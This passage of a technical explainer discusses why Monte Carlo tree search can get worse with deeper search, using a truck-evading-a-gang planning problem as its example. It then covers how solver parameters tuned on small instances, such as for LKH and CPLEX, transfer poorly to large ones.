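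**Lookahead pathology** occurs when more search leads to worse decisions. Researchers including Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found it in the early 1980s in artificial two-player games, using minimax search, which assumes that both players choose their best moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) recounts a later explanation by Nau and colleagues, who found that pathology was strongest in games with many moves per turn, little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions, and a position score with few distinct levels. Other researchers have found it in single-agent path-finding, which is closer to the truck's problem.

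Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether MCTS has the same weakness. They generated games in which every position is a win or a loss, and varied the "critical rate", the probability that a move other than the designated best one turns a winning position into a losing one. For each combination of settings, they ran MCTS on 500 games with between 10 and 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, MCTS chose worse first moves when given more simulations, regardless of the exploration constant, the number of moves available each turn or the method for scoring positions. At 0.9 the effect depended on those settings, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

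The cause is averaging. A search that explores too evenly spreads its simulations over the whole tree. Far enough down, the good and bad branches contain nearly the same share of winning positions, so their averages become hard to tell apart even if the solver scores every position correctly. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is large enough. For 1,000 simulations, their condition requires a constant of about 8,500 in games worth +1 or −1. The truck's constant was 2,000 with rewards of up to 2,000, equivalent to about 1 on that scale, so the proof doesn't apply. However, Nguyen and Ramanujan often found pathology in experiments with constants much lower than the proof requires.

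Averaging could contribute to the truck's failures at depths 4 to 19, because long simulated trips with many random moves may make it harder to tell a good first step from a bad one. It explains the recovery at depth 22 less naturally, since longer trips should make this harder still. The experiment also increases the number of simulations, whereas the truck's budget was fixed and only its depth changed.

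**Search traps** are a more specific weakness. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a level-$k$ trap as a position from which the opponent can force a win in $k$ of its own moves. In chess, the paper reports traps at levels of 5 or less in roughly 12% of grandmaster games after 47 half-moves (single turns by one player). When allowed to examine as many positions as minimax, MCTS detected a level-3 trap but tended to miss those at levels 5 and 7. In one position with a level-5 trap, it rated the losing move at −0.066 and the move it preferred at −0.056, on a scale where a certain loss is −1.

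Even when MCTS started inside the trap and had ten times as many simulations as minimax needed, its estimate for traps at level 5 or above generally stayed far too high. In the level-5 case, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the forced loss.

A dead-end street could be a trap for the truck if the gang followed it in. A depth-1 search looks only at the next move, and with 1,000 simulations for five actions it can estimate the risk of immediate capture well. A deeper search might overlook a specific sequence of moves that leads to capture when most of its simulated trips are harmless. That could explain the extra captures at middling depths, but the explanation depends on an opponent that exploits mistakes. The truck's model treats the gang's movements as random, so traps are less likely to matter than in chess.

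Jiang and colleagues studied a different reason to prefer a short horizon, which is that the planner's model may be inaccurate. When a planner estimates transition probabilities from a few observations, a long horizon gives it more ways to exploit errors in those estimates. They proved that raising the discount factor used for planning enlarges the set of policies that could be optimal under some transition model. In a problem with 10 states and two actions, the set can grow from one policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible ones. Choosing among so many policies with little data leads to overfitting, just as an overly flexible curve follows the noise in a small sample.

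In their experiments on 1,000 random problems of that size, the true discount factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning averaged well below that and rose with the amount of data. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) also finds support for shorter horizons, especially when the planner can't observe the full state. A truck with unreliable information about the gang might therefore benefit from a shallower search.

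The truck in the depth sweeps had an accurate model, but Jiang and colleagues show that sampling can have the same effect as an inaccurate one. They ran MCTS with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision on RockSample, a test problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, and tuned the exploration constant separately for each search depth. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

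This makes quality rise with depth to a single peak and then fall. The truck's scores on the larger map instead dip at middle depths, and the best depths are among the deepest tried. Sampling error may well hurt the truck at some depth above 28, but it doesn't explain why depth 1 beat depths 4 to 19. The street with danger within search range and the goal beyond it reproduces that dip more directly than the other mechanisms do.

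### Effective horizon instead of state count

If distance and danger determine the depth a solver needs, the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, propose a better one. They start from a simple planner that tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ trips of random moves, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. If there are $A$ actions and $m_k$ is the smallest number of random trips that gives the planner at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy, the effective horizon is

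$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

The effective horizon combines search depth and sampling effort on one scale. With five actions, a problem that needs one step of exhaustive search and 125 random trips has an effective horizon of 4, because the search step adds 1 and the trips add 3 (125 is five cubed). The total number of simulated steps grows in proportion to $A^H$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the effective horizon.

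The effective horizon depends on how actions earn the reward as well as on the distance to the goal. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, random moves find a four-step sequence once in 625 attempts and a ten-step sequence once in almost 10 million, so the effective horizon is about as long as the sequence. But if every correct action adds to the reward, the effective horizon stays short, even when the whole reward arrives at the end, because random attempts show which first action is better. A road map with many routes to the goal should lie between these cases.

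Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 problems without randomness, taken from Atari games and other benchmarks. The problems ranged in size from tens to tens of millions of states. They compared predictions of difficulty with the number of steps that two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, took to find an optimal policy.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN |
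|---|---|---|
| States × actions × episode length | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Search depth, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Search depth alone was a much better predictor than the number of states. Adding information from random trips beyond that depth improved the prediction further. In about two-thirds of the problems, no deeper search was necessary because choosing the action with the best value when followed by random play was optimal.

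These results measure how long algorithms take to learn, not how well a fixed MCTS configuration plans, and the truck's moves are noisy. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) study noise in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. The same one-step rule still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the problems. Their version of the effective horizon replaces $m_k$ with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the values of the best and next-best actions, on a scale where total rewards run from 0 to 1. With five actions and $k=1$, a gap of 0.1 gives an effective horizon of about 3.9, and a gap of 0.01 gives about 6.7. If a distant goal gives the first steps nearly equal values under random play, the gap shrinks and the problem becomes harder,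 even if the number of intersections stays the same.

The effective horizon is hard to calculate for large problems, mainly because it requires a complete table of states and transitions, which is rarely available. Both of the truck's maps are small enough for the calculation. Comparing their effective horizons at the same discount factor would show whether the larger map requires more lookahead or only has more roads.

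## Number of simulations and the growth of the search tree

A search deep enough to reach the goal helps little if the solver can sample only a tiny fraction of the action sequences of that length. With five actions per step, there are about 2 million sequences of length 9 and about 3 × 10^17 of length 25. The truck's solver ran 100 simulations per decision on the smaller map and 1,000 on the larger, so it could try at most one sequence in 20,000 at depth 9 and one in 300 trillion at depth 25.

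If the solver spread 1,000 simulations evenly, they would cover all 625 sequences of four actions but not all 3,125 sequences of five. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this growth on a simulated navigation task by counting the nodes MCTS must add to its tree before it has explored ten states at a given depth. The count rises exponentially from depth 2 to depth 9.

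The tenfold larger budget on the 45-intersection map was far too small to offset the growth of the search tree. With 100 simulations, a solver could cover every sequence of length 9 if there were only about 1.67 actions per step. With 1,000 simulations at depth 25, it could cover every sequence only if there were about 1.32. Covering every sequence at that depth with 1.67 actions per step would have taken about 360,000 simulations.

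And yet the depth-25 solver did well with 1,000. Full coverage clearly isn't necessary.

### How selective search stretches a budget

MCTS gives most of its simulations to actions that have done well so far. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the selection formula that the truck's solver uses, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). They point out that ignoring half the actions at every step reduces the search's work by a factor of $2^D$ at depth $D$. At depth 25 the factor is 34 million, which still leaves about 9 billion sequences.

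In tests on random two-player games with $B$ moves per turn and depth $D$, UCT needed roughly $B^{D/2}$ simulations to settle on the correct move, instead of $B^D$. With five actions, this would be about 1,400 simulations at depth 9 and 550 million at depth 25. The comparison with the truck is loose, because moves in those games had deterministic outcomes and UCT needed fewer simulations when some errors were allowed.

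Selection can favor the better action only if early simulations show a difference between actions. Suppose the goal is ten roads ahead on a straight street and the search depth is 25. The solver divides its simulations evenly among five actions, and after the first move each simulated truck goes forward or back at random. The truck reaches the goal in time on 6.4% of trips that start forward and 2.3% of trips that start back. With 1,000 simulations, each action gets 200 trips, and moving back first produces at least as many arrivals as moving forward first only about 3% of the time. With 100 simulations, that rises to about 42%.

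If the distance and the search depth both double, the shares of successful trips fall to 0.66% and 0.26%. Even with 1,000 simulations, the wrong direction then does at least as well as the right one about 43% of the time, so doubling the distance cancels the benefit of running ten times as many simulations.

Chance also limits how much selection can narrow the search, because the solver can't control the outcomes of its actions. If the truck and the gang can each end up in three places after every action, each step has nine possible outcomes. Even if the solver has settled on one action at each step, 1,000 simulations are spread over 729 possible histories after three steps. Kocsis and Szepesvári warn that when the search seldom returns to the same states, UCT does no better than sampling actions evenly.

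### A cost that doesn't depend on the number of states

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) proves that a planner can choose well without examining most of a large problem. The algorithm, sparse sampling, starts at the current state and draws $C$ random next states for each of the $k$ actions. It repeats this from each sampled state down to depth $H$, where it gives every state a value of zero. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best average as the state's value.

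The proof requires a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action, rewards no larger than some $R_{\max}$ in size, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Under these conditions, the resulting policy falls short of the optimal one by at most $\varepsilon$ from every state. The running time grows as $(kC)^H$, with

$$H = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}{4R_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

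The number of states appears neither in this formula nor in the one for $C$. A map with ten times as many intersections would have a hundred times as many joint positions of truck and gang, so each pass of value iteration would take at least a hundred times as long, but sparse sampling would take no longer. More intersections therefore need not make this kind of planner perform worse, provided the horizon it needs stays short.

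The computation needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the horizon. To keep the loss within 200 points, the penalty for one step, the formula gives a depth of 101 with the smaller map's discount factor and 248 with the larger map's. At a depth of 248, the bound on the running time has nearly 4,000 digits. Even with only three samples per action, every state has 15 branches, so each extra step multiplies the work by 15. Kearns and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the problem, no planner that relies only on such a simulator can avoid this exponential growth.

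The truck's larger map is small enough that sampling seems wasteful. It has 2,025 joint positions, so working backwards through 25 steps takes about 253,000 evaluations of a position and an action. This is far fewer than the 3 × 10^17 action sequences because those sequences repeatedly pass through the same positions.

### UCT's guarantee and its worst case

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing the wrong action falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. Their theorem applies to problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1, with the exploration bonus multiplied by the number of steps. The probability falls as a power of the number of simulations, but the exponent is proportional to the square of the gap in value between the best action and the next best. The guarantee is therefore weakest where a distant goal makes the first actions nearly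 equal in value.

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows how slow convergence can be, using a path of $D$ junctions where the choice at each is to continue or turn off. With $D = 20$, turning off at the first junction earns 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last, where continuing earns 1. The best plan is to continue to the end, but at every junction before the last, continuing looks worse than turning off.

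Until a simulation finds the final reward, turning off has the higher average reward, so UCT turns off at least as often as it continues. At most half of the simulations that reach a junction continue past it, so the search needs at least $2^{20}$ simulations, or about a million, to reach the end of a 20-junction path once. A budget of 1,000 simulations wouldn't be enough even for a path of ten junctions, which needs at least 1,024.

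The true number is far larger, because the bonus for a neglected action grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits. Coquelin and Munos show that if a junction has $n$ visits, the one before it must have at least $e^{n/(2D^2)}$. By the halving argument, the eighth junction needs at least 8,192 visits. The seventh then needs about 28,000, the sixth more than 10^15, and the fifth a number with hundreds of billions of digits.

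For a variant with a larger bonus, Coquelin and Munos give a minimum of 10^156,837 simulations at the same depth. That figure depends on an algebra error, in which the powers of $D$ in the denominator are added as 1 + 2 + 3 + ... instead of 1 + 2 + 4 + .... The corrected minimum is below one simulation, so the bound is trivial. The argument for standard UCT doesn't use this step.

Roads to a distant goal can have a mild version of this structure, since every extra step loses 200 points before the reward arrives. Coquelin and Munos propose a safer formula with much larger bonuses near the start of the search. But it tries the first actions almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when one branch contains only good outcomes and the other only bad ones. Extra exploration can also make decisions worse. In some of the games that Nguyen and Ramanujan tested, MCTS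 tended to choose worse moves with more simulations, and this was clearest at high exploration constants.

### An exploration constant that fits the returns

The convergence proof assumes returns between 0 and 1. Schmöcker and colleagues explain that if returns range from $a$ to $b$, the exploration constant must be multiplied by $b-a$ to preserve the result.

A deeper search can widen the range of total rewards even if the individual rewards stay the same. On the truck's smaller map, totals at depth 9 run from 2,000 points for immediate arrival to −2,000 for capture. At depth 25 on the larger map, a capture on the last step comes after 24 penalties, so the total can fall to about −3,400. The range grows by about 35%, which is less than the doubling of the constant in the experiment.

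Schmöcker and colleagues tested a rule that adjusts the constant during the search, setting it to twice the standard deviation of all the action values in the tree. They compared it with a fixed constant of 16, the best single value across their benchmarks, and averaged at least 2,000 runs for each score. In Triangle Tireworld, a car must reach its destination despite the risk of flat tyres. Cooperative Recon is a reconnaissance task. Higher scores are better in both.

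| Task and constant | 100 simulations | 500 simulations | 2,500 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld, fixed at 16 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 34.4 |
| Triangle Tireworld, adjusted | 49.5 | 77.3 | 82.6 |
| Cooperative Recon, fixed at 16 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Cooperative Recon, adjusted | 4.9 | 6.1 | 11.6 |

On the tyre problem, the fixed constant did worse with 2,500 simulations than the adjusted one did with 100. On the reconnaissance task, extra simulations made the fixed constant's results steadily worse. But a fixed constant chosen for that task and budget scored 12.8 with 2,500 simulations, so the decline doesn't show that the task is unsuited to MCTS.

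Across all the benchmarks, the adjusted constant scored 40% higher on average than the fixed value of 16, but only 4% higher with both methods tuned for each task and budget. The rule is therefore useful mainly because it carries over between problems with different rewards. It does not help when the goal lies beyond the search depth.

### More depth on the same budget

Searching deeper with the same number of simulations can make decisions worse, because the later steps add random variation to each simulation's total. If they double the standard deviation of the totals without changing the average difference between two first actions, the solver needs four times as many simulations to distinguish the actions as reliably. In the RockSample experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the best depth rose with the number of simulations, which is consistent with this effect.

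*Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) reports that on DeepSea, a problem that calls for long-range exploration, a learning algorithm kept improving as its lookahead rose to 100 steps. When the lookahead values were estimated with MCTS instead, intermediate depths worked best. Deeper lookahead was useful in itself, but the sampled MCTS estimates of it were less reliable.

Israelsen and colleagues made a similar compromise in later work with the truck. To generate data from 500 random deliveries, they chose an MCTS solver with a depth of only 3 and 1,000 simulations because it worked best across the widest variety of deliveries "under modest computing constraints". Five actions give 125 sequences at that depth, so 1,000 simulations allow about eight for each. The choice makes sense for a mixed set of deliveries, but it doesn't show that a depth of 3 is enough for the most distant goals.

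### Decisions with a deadline

A real truck has to choose before it reaches the next intersection. If one simulated step took 10 microseconds, 1,000 simulations of 25 steps would take a quarter of a second. The 360,000 simulations needed to match the smaller map's coverage would take 90 seconds, and the gang would have moved by then. The MDP doesn't include this delay, because in the model the truck and the gang stand still while the solver runs.

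MCTS can stop at any moment and return the best action it has found, so it still produces a decision under a deadline, though a worse one. An engineer can also fix the number of simulations to keep the computing time predictable. But a faster computer won't necessarily improve the decisions. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) tested a planner that searches with a learned model of the game. More simulations improved its play in Go and Gomoku, but its Pacman results got worse once the simulations numbered in the thousands, possibly because errors in the model accumulated. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the number of simulations before wider use.

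### Better values and shared samples

A solver can search less deeply if it has better values for the states at the depth limit. In the bound on planning loss from the previous section, halving the largest error in those values has the same effect as searching 13.5 steps deeper at a discount factor of 0.95. Searching 13 fewer steps reduces the number of action sequences by a factor of about 1.2 billion. For the truck, a table of road distances to the goal would be a first estimate that takes little compute, though it would not account for a gang waiting beyond the search depth.

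Another approach is to search before the time limit applies. *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints* (2024) deals with routes that collect rewards within a limited travel budget. An earlier version of its planner considered only the nearest few stops at each step, to save time during the trip. The newer version uses MCTS beforehand to train a neural network, so the search can consider more stops.

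A solver can also reuse samples. Many of the truck's action sequences lead to the same joint position at the same step, and a solver that combines their results gets more information from each simulation. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) extends this idea to problems with continuous states, where two simulations almost never reach exactly the same state. Its planner draws one shared set of next states for each step and evaluates every candidate action against the whole set, weighting each state according to how likely the action is to lead there.

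Because the samples don't branch, the number needed grows with the fifth power of the horizon instead of exponentially. Apart from logarithmic factors, doubling the horizon multiplies the number of samples by 32 and the number of value updates by 512. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, known transition probabilities and exact values at the depth limit. It also requires the shared states to be plausible results of every action. If the actions lead to very different places, few of the samples are useful for any one action, and the advantage over branching can disappear.

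Lev-Yehudi and Indelman tested the planner on steering a simulated object in a rotating frame, with a horizon of 50 steps. The planner took at most 0.7 seconds per decision and matched or beat two tree-search planners that had between 0.01 and 1 second. A simple controller guided all three planners, and it became less suitable as the rotation sped up. The tree-search planners' results then fell clearly, and they stayed competitive only with the longest time limits, while the new planner's results stayed fairly steady.

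On a simulated Moon landing, the tree planners did best with short time budgets and worse with longer ones. The new planner ran on a graphics processor and the tree planners on an ordinary one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware. The new planner also used shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover. We don't yet know how well the method would work on a road network with a pursuer, where two turns can lead to entirely different streets.

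### Dividing the road network into regions

A planner can also shorten the horizon by making larger decisions. Suppose the 45-intersection map consists of regions with about nine intersections each, and a delivery crosses five of them. If the planner chooses among four neighbouring regions each time, there are 1,024 possible sequences of regions, about as many as the solver has simulations. A second search must then find a route through each region, but over a much shorter distance.

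In *AlphaRoute*, Luo, Wang and colleagues applied this kind of division to a different problem, routing up to 5,000 vehicles to reduce congestion. Their system prepares four plans for each region: the shortest travel time on empty roads, the shortest distance, the fewest traffic lights, and a plan that allows for other vehicles. MCTS then searches over combinations of these plans, using a neural network to estimate how good each traffic situation is.

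In simulations, AlphaRoute cut average travel time by 13% on a Beijing road network with 309 intersections and by 31% on a Manhattan network with 214, compared with sending every vehicle along its shortest route. Compared with the best rival method, it cut travel time by 2% and 7%, so rival methods could already achieve most of the gain over shortest routes. Neither network had a pursuer.

Dividing the network into regions doesn't remove exponential growth, because four plans for each of $M$ regions give $4^M$ combinations at every time step. Travel times improved with more regions, but Luo and colleagues chose four to limit the computation. Four regions give 256 combinations per step, or nearly 17 million over three steps. The system keeps at most five of the resulting traffic situations at each level of the search tree. Keeping fewer situations or planning in longer time steps made travel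 times worse.

For the truck, the main loss would come at the borders between regions. The best way to avoid the gang might be to enter a neighbouring region for two intersections and come back, but a planner that commits to crossing one region at a time would never evaluate that route. The gang can also move between regions, so a route that is safe when the truck enters a region may be blocked before the truck gets across.

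## Solver parameters tuned on small instances

Israelsen and colleagues found good search depths for the truck by trying ten values on each map. This approach is impractical for a solver with dozens of interacting parameters. CPLEX, a widely used commercial optimisation program, has at least 76 parameters that users can change. Engineers often tune such solvers with an automated configurator, a program that repeatedly runs the solver on training instances to search for parameter values that improve the results.

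### Why training instances are small

Styles, Hoos and Müller (2012), in *Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, describe the usual procedure. An engineer collects training instances that resemble the intended use and runs the configurator 10 to 25 times with different random choices. Each run produces one final configuration, and the engineer keeps the one that performs best on the training instances.

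A configurator works best when it can make thousands of evaluations per run. If the solver needs hours for each instance, a single configurator run can take up to a year.

Styles and Hoos (2013), in *Ordered Racing Protocols for Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, consider three options for tuning a solver when each evaluation is slow. The engineer can accept far fewer evaluations. The engineer can also stop every evaluation at a strict time limit, but nearly all of them will hit the limit and give no guidance until the configurator finds a much faster configuration. Or the engineer can train on easier instances, which are usually smaller, and hope that the result carries over to the harder ones.

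### Three hundred tuning runs

Styles and colleagues tried the third option on LKH, a leading solver for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities). With its default settings, LKH could take several hours on instances with thousands of cities, so they trained on instances with 200 to 1,500 cities, which it solved in under a minute. They ran a configurator called ParamILS 300 times, for 24 hours each time, and tested all 300 final configurations on 3,192 instances with up to 6,000 cities.

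The score was the time LKH took to reach a target tour length, which the researchers obtained from a long run with the default settings. A run that did not reach the target within the time limit counted as ten times the limit. A speed-up of 2 means the tuned settings halved the average time, including these penalties, and a speed-up below 1 means they were slower than the default settings.

To estimate what an engineer with fewer runs would get, the researchers drew 10, 25 or 50 of the 300 runs at random, picked the configuration that was fastest on the small instances, and repeated this 100,000 times. The table gives the median results.

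| Runs to choose from | Speed-up on small instances | Speed-up on large instances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 3.47 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 4.09 | 0.67 |

The chosen configuration was slower than the default on large instances in all three cases, and more tuning made it even slower. With 100 days of computing time, the speed-up was 4.88 on the small instances but only 0.61 on the large ones.

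A speed-up of 0.67 doesn't necessarily mean that the tuned solver was slower on most large instances, because runs that miss the target are penalised. The default settings took about 214 hours for the whole test set, so the tuned solver's total was about 319 hours. Styles and Hoos give a two-hour limit for this test, so each failure counts as 20 hours. If the default settings never failed, five or six failures by the tuned solver among the 3,192 instances could account for the difference.

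### Why more tuning made the choice worse

The configurator had found good configurations. One of the 300 was 3.19 times as fast as the default on the large instances, but it didn't stand out on the small ones.

Suppose that one tuning run in 20 produces a misleading configuration, which makes the solver 4 times as fast on small instances but only 0.6 times as fast on large ones. The other runs produce sound configurations, which make it 2.5 times as fast on small instances and 1.3 times as fast on large ones. An engineer who picks the configuration with the best result on small instances will choose a misleading one whenever any run produces one. The chance of that is 40% with 10 runs, 72% with 25 and 92% with 50.

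This is a selection effect, but chance alone can't explain the falling speed-ups. If speed on small instances were unrelated to speed on large ones, extra runs would raise the speed-up on small instances and leave the speed-up on large ones about the same. Because the speed-up on large instances falls, the configurations that do best on small instances must tend to be worse than average on large ones. Styles and Hoos report a negative correlation between the two for LKH. They point out that a configurator that always found the fastest settings for the training instances would have missed every configuration that did well on the large ones.

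They don't identify the parameters responsible. LKH prepares each instance before its main search. One possible explanation is that shortening this preparation saves time on 500 cities but makes the main search much longer on 5,000.

Overfitting to the training instances could also contribute, because the usual procedure tunes and selects on the same set. *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection* proves a related result for solvers that choose among several parameter settings for each instance: overfitting becomes inevitable if the set of settings is large. Styles and Hoos say, without giving figures, that the small training instances were a sufficient guide to good configurations for other easy instances. This suggests that size or difficulty was the main problem for LKH.

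### Selecting on harder instances

Styles and colleagues still tuned the solver on small instances but changed how they chose the final configuration. They tested the tuned configurations on a separate set of intermediate instances, each of which took between 350 and 580 seconds to solve with the default settings, and kept the fastest configuration. The table gives median speed-ups on the large instances.

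| Tuned on | Selected on | 10 runs | 25 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Small | Intermediate | 1.29 | 1.52 | 1.71 |
| Intermediate | Intermediate | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Testing a configuration on the intermediate instances added about 20 hours to each 24-hour tuning run. The new method also performed best when all three methods had the same total computing time.

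Tuning on intermediate instances had two disadvantages. A 24-hour run allows only about 150 to 250 solutions at the default speed, compared with at least 1,000 on the small instances, so the configurator gets less information. The method also tuned and selected configurations on the same instances. With 50 runs, the chosen configuration had a speed-up of 2.08 on that set but only 0.97 on the large instances.

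The successful method selected parameters on instances that were both harder and new to the configurator. Selecting on new small instances would have shown how much each change contributed.

Both papers probably misstate the definition of "intermediate" instances. They place these between the 12.5th and 20th percentiles of difficulty in the test set, which would make them easier than most of it. But the intermediate instances were harder than the average test instance, which took about 240 seconds with the default settings. The intended range was probably 12.5 to 20 per cent of the running time at the 99th percentile. That time was 2,900 seconds, so the range would be about 363 to 580 seconds, and the figures for CPLEX fit the same reading. An engineer who followed the printed definition would use instances that were much too easy.

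Styles and Hoos later made the selection more efficient by racing the configurations. All configurations start on the easiest intermediate instance and move on to harder ones, and a configuration drops out once it is significantly slower than the leader. With 50 days of computing time, racing gave LKH a median speed-up of 1.85, compared with 1.52 for testing every configuration on the full set. An ideal selector that always picked the best configuration would have reached 2.11. With 100 days, racing matched the ideal selector at 2.29.

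No selector can help if tuning produces no good candidates. When Styles and Hoos tuned LKH with a different configurator, SMAC, even the ideal selector reached only 1.25 after 100 days. SMAC had beaten ParamILS on one of the CPLEX problems, so its weak result on LKH doesn't mean it is a poor configurator in general.

### Two cases with better transfer

Tuning on easy instances did work for CPLEX. Styles and colleagues tuned it on optimisation problems from planning wildlife corridors for grizzly bears. CPLEX solved the training problems in 1 to 10 seconds with its default settings, and the test set included much harder ones. With the usual procedure, the median speed-up on the test set was about 1.6 for 10, 25 and 50 tuning runs, higher than on the training set. Choosing among the tuned settings by their performance on problems of intermediate difficulty raised the speed-ups to 1.94, 2.24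 and 2.64, respectively.

The settings may have carried over better on the wildlife problems because these all came from one application, whereas the travelling-salesman instances were a mixture of industrial and geographic ones. But the wildlife problems were sorted by running time rather than size, so the result supports transfer to harder problems and not necessarily to larger ones. The usual procedure also had at least a 5% chance of choosing a configuration slower than the default. Two of the configurations had speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.4 in training but only 0.5 on the test set.

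The third experiment used Fuego, a program that plays Go with MCTS. The board was always 7×7, and only the number of playouts (simulated games) changed. The researchers tuned the settings with 10,000 playouts, used 100,000 for intermediate selection and tested with 300,000. The experiment therefore shows how settings carry over to a larger simulation budget, not to a larger board.

They divided each tuned version's win rate against the default by the default's win rate against itself. With 30 runs to choose from, the usual procedure gave a median ratio of 0.94 when the tuned version played black and 1.25 when it played white. Selecting with 100,000 playouts raised these to 1.17 and 1.41. A tenfold increase in simulations, like the one between the truck's two maps, might therefore change which settings are best.

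The Go results are noisier because each game gives only a win or a loss. During tuning, ParamILS ran at most 200 games per configuration. If two configurations have true win rates within one percentage point of each other, 200 games will misrank them about a fifth of the time.

### Settings that change with size

If the best value of a parameter changes with problem size, an engineer can tune a formula that sets the value from the size, instead of tuning a single number. For example, evolutionary algorithms often represent a solution as a string of $n$ bits and improve it by flipping bits at random. A common choice is to flip each bit with probability $1/n$, so that one bit flips on average whatever the string's length.

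A flip rate of $1/n$ is 5% for a string of 20 bits. If an engineer finds that 5% works well and keeps it for strings of 200 bits, each new string will have ten changes on average. When only one bit is still wrong, the chance of flipping that bit and no other is then about 1 in 540,000. With a rate of 1/200, it is about 1 in 540, a thousand times higher. Tests on 20-bit strings can't distinguish a fixed rate of 5% from $1/n$, because the two are equal at that length.

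A similar problem arises in setting the truck's search depth. If the goal is four roads away, a fixed depth of 10 is the same as a depth of 2.5 times the distance. If the goal is ten roads away, the fixed depth is still 10, but the scaled depth is 25. An engineer would have to test at least two distances to choose between the two rules.

*Predicting parameter configurations for tuning effective algorithms on very large instances* (Mascia, Birattari and Stützle) fits a formula relating the best parameter setting to instance size on several small sizes, then extends it to much larger ones. The paper tests this method on the quadratic assignment problem, where facilities must be assigned to locations so that facilities with heavy traffic between them are close together. The solver improves one solution through small changes and occasionally makes a larger jump to escape a solution that small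 changes can't improve. A single parameter sets the balance between small changes and larger jumps.

The best balance between improving the current solution and jumping to a different one depends on running time as well as instance size. A solver with little time should concentrate on improvement, while one with more time can also jump. On a very large instance, the solver needs most of its time for improvement even if it runs for hours. Tuning on small instances with a short time limit may therefore produce better parameters for large instances than tuning with a long one.

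For each size $s$, the method chooses a tuning time $t(s)$ and a parameter value $m(s,t(s))$, with the general form of both formulas fixed in advance. It then looks for the version that minimises

$$\sum_s w(s)\left[C_m(s;t(s)) - C_B(s;t(s))\right]$$

Here $C_m$ is the cost of the solution found with the formula's parameter value, $C_B$ is the cost with the best value for that size and time, and $w(s)$ is a weight. The weights can reduce the influence of very small instances, which may be poor guides to large ones. The method also fits the weights, so it needs a rule against setting them all to zero, which would make the sum zero for any formula.

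Mascia and colleagues report that the extrapolated settings were extremely close to the best ones for very large instances. Their 2013 paper presents the protocol for local-search solvers more generally, but the proof of concept involved only one parameter. The method requires finding the best setting at every small size, which is much harder for a solver with 76 parameters. It also requires a formula with the right shape, because two formulas can agree on the small sizes and give very different values for a large one.

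Styles and colleagues modified LKH so that several of its parameters could grow with the number of cities, but the usual procedure still chose configurations that were slower than the default. Although the configurator could use the new options, it still selected configurations only by how well they worked on small instances.

### Tuning at full size

Tuning on large instances is slow when each run has to continue until the solver succeeds. If the solver instead returns its best answer after a fixed time, the engineer decides how long each run takes.

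*Beyond the Heatmap (2024)* tested 864 combinations of parameter values for travelling-salesman solvers based on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), separately for instances of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 cities. These solvers start with a complete tour, then repeatedly remove several links between cities and reconnect the tour in another way. A table called a heatmap guides the search with estimates of how likely each link is to belong to the best tour.

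One parameter limits how many links a single change can replace. The table gives the best value found for each type of guidance. Att-GCN, DIMES and DIFUSCO use neural networks, and SoftDist uses a formula based on distance. GT-Prior uses how often the best tours connect a city to its nearest neighbour, its second-nearest and so on.

| Guidance | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
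| None | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Att-GCN | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| DIMES | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| DIFUSCO | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| SoftDist | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| GT-Prior | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The best limit was lower at 10,000 cities than at 1,000 in every row. But the solver had only 0.01 seconds per city on the largest size, compared with 0.1 on the two smaller ones, so this doesn't show that larger instances need smaller changes. As in the work by Mascia and colleagues, the best setting depended on both size and time, and the experiment changed both.

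Some of the differences between sizes may also be accidental. For GT-Prior at 1,000 cities, a second tuning method chose different values for three parameters, and the tours remained 0.85% longer than the best ones. When several settings perform almost equally well, it matters little which one the tuning selects.

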